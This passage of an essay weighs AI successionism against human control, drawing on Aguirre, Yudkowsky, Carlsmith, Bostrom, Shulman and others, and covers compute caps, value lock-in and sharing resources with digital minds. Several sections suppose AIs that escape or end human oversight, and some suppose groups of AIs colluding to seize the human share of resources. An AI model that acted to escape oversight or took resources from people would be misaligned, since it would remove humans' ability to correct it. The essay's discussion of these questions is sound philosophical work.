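The encyclical also describes a duty to remain human. Vox's Samuel connects it with the view that technology should cure diseases but not augment the species. That line is hard to draw, since a vaccine gives healthy people an immunity they didn't have before. Samuel herself objects that "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming changed what people ate, which reshaped their jaws, and algorithms are now reshaping their attention. She doesn't expect people to look the same in a thousand or a million years, and she wants a humanism that helps them decide which changes to welcome.

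She takes the phrase "the naive version of humanism" from Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), Vallor describes contempt for humanity as a symptom of loneliness, exhaustion and the breakdown of institutions and networks of care. Vallor is a humanist herself, but doesn't think the inherited version is good enough. In *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), a repost of the interview, she faults that version for speciesism and for ideas about race and gender. She also dislikes its ideal of a rational individual who needs nobody else.

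Vallor's diagnosis doesn't refute Faggella, since lonely people can have good arguments. It does suggest that humanists should protect the ways people look after one another, which could survive large changes to their bodies and brains. Successionists may say that anyone who accepts this has already accepted posthumans and is only arguing about how they should come about. But how they come about matters a great deal, because people remain in charge throughout only if they choose each change for themselves.

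Other humanists do want humanity to stay human permanently. An essay in Berfrois argues that the most neglected goal for the long-term future is "simply making sure that humanity remains human", and that the average person would care about this, unlike many people who think about the long-term future for a living.

### Who may decide for everyone

The average person's wishes matter even if the successor would be wonderful, because a few developers have no right to give away everyone's future. Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi interviewed about Silicon Valley's culture, points out that very few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI. Their personal beliefs may therefore settle questions for a whole civilization. Sun also says that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, which probably discourages insiders from voicing doubts.

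Public enthusiasm for AI wouldn't amount to consent either. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* describes investors such as Marc Andreessen who expect AGI to bring "an indefinite golden age of radical abundance". Someone can want that wealth without agreeing to be replaced.

Most Americans would probably reject the successionists' proposal. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues, 2025) draws on nationally representative surveys from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 responses in all. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings of its own. Yet 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, so some people who want to ban it would apparently still protect it if it existed. Support for a ban doesn't show how long people want it to last, and opinions may have changed since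 2023.

Successionists can answer that nobody voted on the steam engine either. But people who disliked its effects on their lives could form unions and change the law, and their grandchildren could change it again. Extinction would leave nobody to do that. Successionists can also object that a vote among humans leaves out the minds with the most to gain, much as men once voted on whether women should vote. This comparison is weak while those minds don't exist, because the women already existed and were being wronged by their exclusion. Once conscious AIs exist, the comparison becomes much stronger, and they would need a say as well.

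The consent argument therefore supports human control until those affected agree to give it up. It also counts against making human rule permanent, because that would bind every later generation without asking them. Yoshua Bengio backed something closer to conditional control in October 2025, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports building it.

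It is harder to say how many people would have to agree. If everyone had to, one person could block a successor forever. A majority could perhaps hand over the government, as voters do at elections, but it couldn't fairly vote for the minority to die.

### Keeping AI a tool

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a way to keep humans in charge. He objects to AI that combines high intelligence, generality (competence at many kinds of task) and autonomy (the ability to pursue goals without supervision), because it could replace people rather than help them. AI that lacks at least one of these can still be a very powerful tool. For instance, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins does one task extremely well without pursuing goals of its own. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide most of what people want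 from AI, including new medicines and faster science, so people would lose less than it seems by giving up autonomous superintelligence.

His main limit is on computing power, because the most capable models need so much of it. He suggests a cap of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Governments would track large amounts of computing power and set stricter safety standards for riskier systems. Developers of the most dangerous combinations would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful.

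A successionist can reply that such a cap will fail. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller and smaller machines. Tools are also easy to turn into agents. A programmer can take a model that answers questions, give it a web browser and run it in a loop until it reaches a goal. Because of these problems, the cap would work better as a delay than as a way to keep AI a tool forever.

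The safety argument in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* rests on the fact that nobody knows how to control an autonomous superintelligence, so it would no longer apply if researchers found out how. People might still prefer AI tools to an autonomous superintelligence at that point, because they want to do important work themselves or simply like running their own affairs. But they would then be choosing human rule for its own sake, and could no longer defend it as a precaution.

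## Provisional control, shared worlds and the danger of lock-in

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants human values to steer the future, but it doesn't have to look human. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose lives he could never understand, and writes, "That's what the Future looks like if things go right." He expects this only if whatever is in charge has inherited human values reliably and in detail. Otherwise he expects something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips. His colleague Nate Soares made the same point in the title of an essay, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free".

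### Why alien minds might be dull

Yudkowsky describes three minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one. One never gets bored, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. Another loves the feeling of having helped a friend but doesn't care whether the friend exists, so it gives itself the feeling without helping anyone. The third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

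A mind needs to explore only until it is unlikely to find anything better. After that it does best, by its own standards, to repeat what works, so even a clever mind might never get bored. Yudkowsky thinks the human appetite for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of evolution that most possible minds wouldn't share.

The first and last of these minds fail Faggella's two tests for a worthy successor. If Yudkowsky is right, those tests are human standards, and a successor would probably meet them only if people carefully designed it to.

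The general argument for fragility is that two goals can lead to similar results in ordinary cases but different results when someone pursues one of them to the extreme. A school that pays some attention to test scores may teach better, but one that cares about nothing else will drill its pupils and perhaps cheat. A superintelligence could have vastly more options than a school, so even a slightly wrong goal might lead it to a worthless outcome. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) sets out this reasoning but doesn't treat it as airtight. It also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples leave out rather particular things. Leaving out flour ruins a cake in a way that leaving out nutmeg doesn't.

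Hanson's hope that AIs will inherit enough from us faces the same problem. It depends on AIs caring about what people care about, and they could know what that is without caring about it themselves. A language model can describe boredom in dozens of languages, for example, but it might not mind repeating itself forever.

### Which humans could be trusted?

Hanson also argues that future humans' values will drift, and Yudkowsky's own fragility argument supports him. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that have no connection to reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would ruin the future if they ran it. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to San Francisco train lines that share a route to West Oakland, then go to different cities. Nearly every theory opposes stealing from the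 poor, but they disagree wildly about what to do with a galaxy.

Soares expects the first AIs to have a jumble of conflicting goals and to sort them out in unpredictable ways. Carlsmith replies that human minds are a jumble too, and that anyone who takes the argument far enough ends up trusting only their own current values, since reading a book or falling in love next week might change them. He doesn't hold this view, and he thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he won't assume that people would agree after enough reflection, which he calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

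He concludes that the problem is partly about the balance of power. People have never all shared the same values, and they have managed to live together partly because no one could take everything. A commenter on the essay objects that if powerful strangers with other values were always a threat, population growth would be bad for us, yet few people would be better off on an Earth with a tenth of its population. This is a good objection to fearing strangers in general, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence that doesn't need anyone else's work.

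In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith considers the rules people already use for living with those who want different things. Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans whose only oddity is that they spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their backyards. A liberal society would leave them alone. He then supposes that they honestly come to own most of the world through hard, skilled work and will one day fill most of the galaxies with paperclips, while everyone else keeps a secure and very large backyard.

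Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from murder. It is more like losing a race to settle empty land, and it doesn't justify the violence that people may use against an invader. A permanent hominid kingdom would have to hold back peaceful AIs as well as murderous ones, and self-defense can't justify holding back the peaceful ones.

Carlsmith would also give some AIs a say. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should do what all of humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Carlsmith asks why the proposal stops at humanity if people by then share the world with AIs that are moral patients. Excluding these AIs because they aren't human would be speciesism, and if having different values were the reason, many humans would be excluded too. He doesn't extend this tolerance to AIs that want to kill people, or to anyone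 who wants to torture or enslave a conscious being, even in their own backyard.

Carlsmith admits that fair rules may not produce a good future. Love, joy and even consciousness could disappear without anyone breaking a law, so those who care about these things need enough power to preserve them. The rules also work best among parties of roughly equal strength. A reviewer of his series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, agrees with most of what it argues for directly but thinks no viable plan for superintelligence exists along these lines. Still, the argument supports humans keeping some power, though not all of it.

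Alexander reaches a similar position in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a reply to Larry Page and e/acc. He would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, lived as distinct individuals and cared about things like art and philosophy. He then imagines that aliens as conscious as we are, and far more advanced, are on their way to kill everyone. He bets that even Page would side with the humans, and argues that if the aliens want to kill humanity, they aren't as superior as they think.

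Williams used his aliens to test loyalty to the species, but Alexander's reply doesn't depend on that loyalty, because it relies on rights to life, liberty and property that the aliens could have too. It also allows human primacy to end peacefully. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember humans fondly, while humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because "sexbots were more fun than real relationships". Many humanists would still call that a tragedy, even though it violates nobody's rights.

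Faggella interviewed Carlsmith for The Trajectory in November 2025. The episode, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, presents the successor as a whole civilization that grows wiser, with AI helping people think more clearly and do better philosophy. This idea of succession is much gentler than Moravec's and is compatible with human control for as long as the learning takes, which might be a very long time.

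### What a delay would cost

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ human-like minds at a time (10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷), and roughly that many potential lives are lost for each century that settling it is delayed.

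Bostrom concludes from this that reducing risk matters more than haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. If there were only one billion years to use, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of them. Cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would save as much on average. Since there is more time than that, Bostrom says such a cut is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

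On the same simplified figures, a century of human control would use one ten-millionth of the available time. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points. That supports Faggella's own case for slowing down.

Permanent control is different because it might itself be an existential risk, the kind of risk in Bostrom's calculation. Existential risk covers extinction but also anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate with no digital minds, in which each star supports 10¹⁰ biological humans, or 10²³ in total. A kingdom that settled every star but never allowed digital minds would have about one quadrillionth as many people as the supercluster could hold with them. Human rulers who welcomed digital minds could avoid that loss, so most of it comes from keeping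 AI a mere tool.

All of this assumes the utilitarian view that we should maximize total well-being, and that a happy life counts equally whenever it happens and whether or not the person exists yet. It also assumes that digital minds would be conscious and have lives worth living. Bostrom says much the same conclusion follows from other views on which a large part of what matters adds up across people and times.

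Permanent human rule could be a near-total loss if possible people count, but a minor one if people's duties are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. On the second view, however, a century's delay might deprive everyone now alive of their chance of a vastly longer life. Bostrom says that someone with this view would have to balance safety against speed.

Waiting also has to make things safer, and it won't unless people use the time well. And rule that is meant to be temporary might never end. If permanent rule would lose nearly everything, a 1% chance of slipping into it would be as bad as 10 million years of delay. People who want provisional control should therefore worry much less about how long it lasts than about whether anyone will be able to end it.

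### How temporary rule could become permanent

No regime has lasted forever. Rulers die, their heirs want different things, and officials misread or ignore old instructions. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could remove these weaknesses and let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. Software doesn't age, and a government could store exact copies of its founding values and check later AIs against them. With enough loyal machines to enforce the law, the government wouldn't need its subjects' cooperation.

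Obedient AI tools would therefore make the eternal hominid kingdom much easier to maintain. This also weakens Faggella's claim that humans can't last unchanged, since a sufficiently determined government might forbid the changes. If the ancient Greeks had had such tools, slavery might have become permanent. People today may be making mistakes that will look just as bad to their descendants.

William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) discusses value as a product of several factors, which helps explain why fixing even a decent set of values forever could be a mistake. Suppose the future's value were the product of five factors, such as freedom and the treatment of digital minds. A civilization that scored 50% on each would achieve only about 3% of the possible value (0.5⁵). If the factors were added instead, it would achieve half. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, which is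 itself a reason not to fix anything yet.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives an example from population ethics. Totalism is the view that more well-being is always better, even if it comes from adding huge numbers of barely happy people. Under critical-level theories, an extra life improves the world only if it is happy enough. A world that is perfect under one theory might be nearly worthless or even bad under the other, so locking in either would be reckless.

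Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks AIs are more likely than people to answer such questions well. He wants to hand them most high-stakes decisions, but only after they have shown that they are aligned, have consistent values and are good at philosophy. He also wants them to remain willing to change their minds and to prove themselves first in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. These conditions are sensible, but skill at philosophy is hard to check. He suggests that professional philosophers could judge an AI's arguments, but they still disagree about population ethics after decades of work.

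A podcast from Forethought discusses whether such a handoff should be reversible. If humans could take back control whenever they liked, they would keep final authority and those given control would in effect be advisers, so the arrangement would still be a form of human primacy. That might be a good way to begin. But Adelstein's full proposal would eventually require people to give up the power to reverse the handoff, and that step needs evidence the most.

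Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection" for the interval. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. *The most important thing we'll ever do* applies this idea to settling space and would have superintelligent AI philosophers do much of the thinking. But someone would have to stop impatient people from launching ships in the meantime, and an authority strong enough to do that for a thousand years might be reluctant to end the reflection.

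Anthropic also treats its demand for human oversight as provisional. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate oversight during the current phase of AI development, because present models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. That reason would weaken if people learned how to check an AI's values.

### A sliver for humans

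Once digital minds exist and matter morally, someone has to decide how much of the world they get. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain why an equal footing could leave humans with very little. Some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. They might think thousands of times faster than people, and so have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Engineers might also free them from boredom with their pleasures and from much of the pain that evolution gave humans. In one of the paper's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

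They could also copy themselves, so a few minds could soon become trillions. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this conflates the size of a population with how well each member benefits from resources, since a large population can have a strong claim even if no individual in it benefits unusually well. The difference matters in practice because, if every copy brought a new claim to a share, a mind could enlarge its side's share by copying itself.

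Shulman and Bostrom think the problem remains even if people reject utilitarianism. On most moral views, need carries some weight in deciding who should receive public help, and super-beneficiaries might have far stronger claims than humans. Humans might commit a terrible wrong if they ignored those claims, but humans might starve if they met them naively.

The proposed solution is to give nearly all resources to digital minds and a small share to humans. If humans kept 0.01%, the outcome would be about 99.99% as good, by the standard of total well-being, as giving digital minds everything. But 0.01% of Bostrom's 10¹³ stars is a billion stars, or one for every eight people now alive. Most people would need far less than their share to have as good a life as they wanted. Fixed shares would also stop digital minds from crowding humans out by copying themselves.

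Adelstein suggests a similar deal based on distance, in which current human values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. Under either version, someone like Faggella would give up almost nothing, and people who want to keep living human lives could do so for as long as they liked. Neither would satisfy people who want humanity to govern everything, but they would have to explain why humanity needs to control the distant regions too.

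It is less clear who would enforce the deal. Minds with 99.99% of the resources could easily take the rest, and could do so legally if they had equal votes. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, which responds to later proposals by Bostrom and Shulman, doubts that institutions in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights would survive an explosion in machine intelligence.

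Humans could keep the means of enforcement, but then the digital minds would still own their stars only with human permission. Several groups of AIs might instead protect the human share because each feared that the others would take its share next, much as small countries benefit when large ones respect borders. That could work for a while, but it would fail if one group grew much stronger than the rest or if all the groups agreed to divide the human share.

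The remaining possibility is to build digital minds that want to keep the promise and will make sure their successors want to keep it too. This requires solving alignment first, at least for this one value. It would also be a small lock-in, since the promise would have to hold forever while everything else stayed open to change. Carlsmith thinks there may be a period when humans and AIs have roughly comparable power. Humans would be wise to negotiate the promise then, while they still have something to offer in return.
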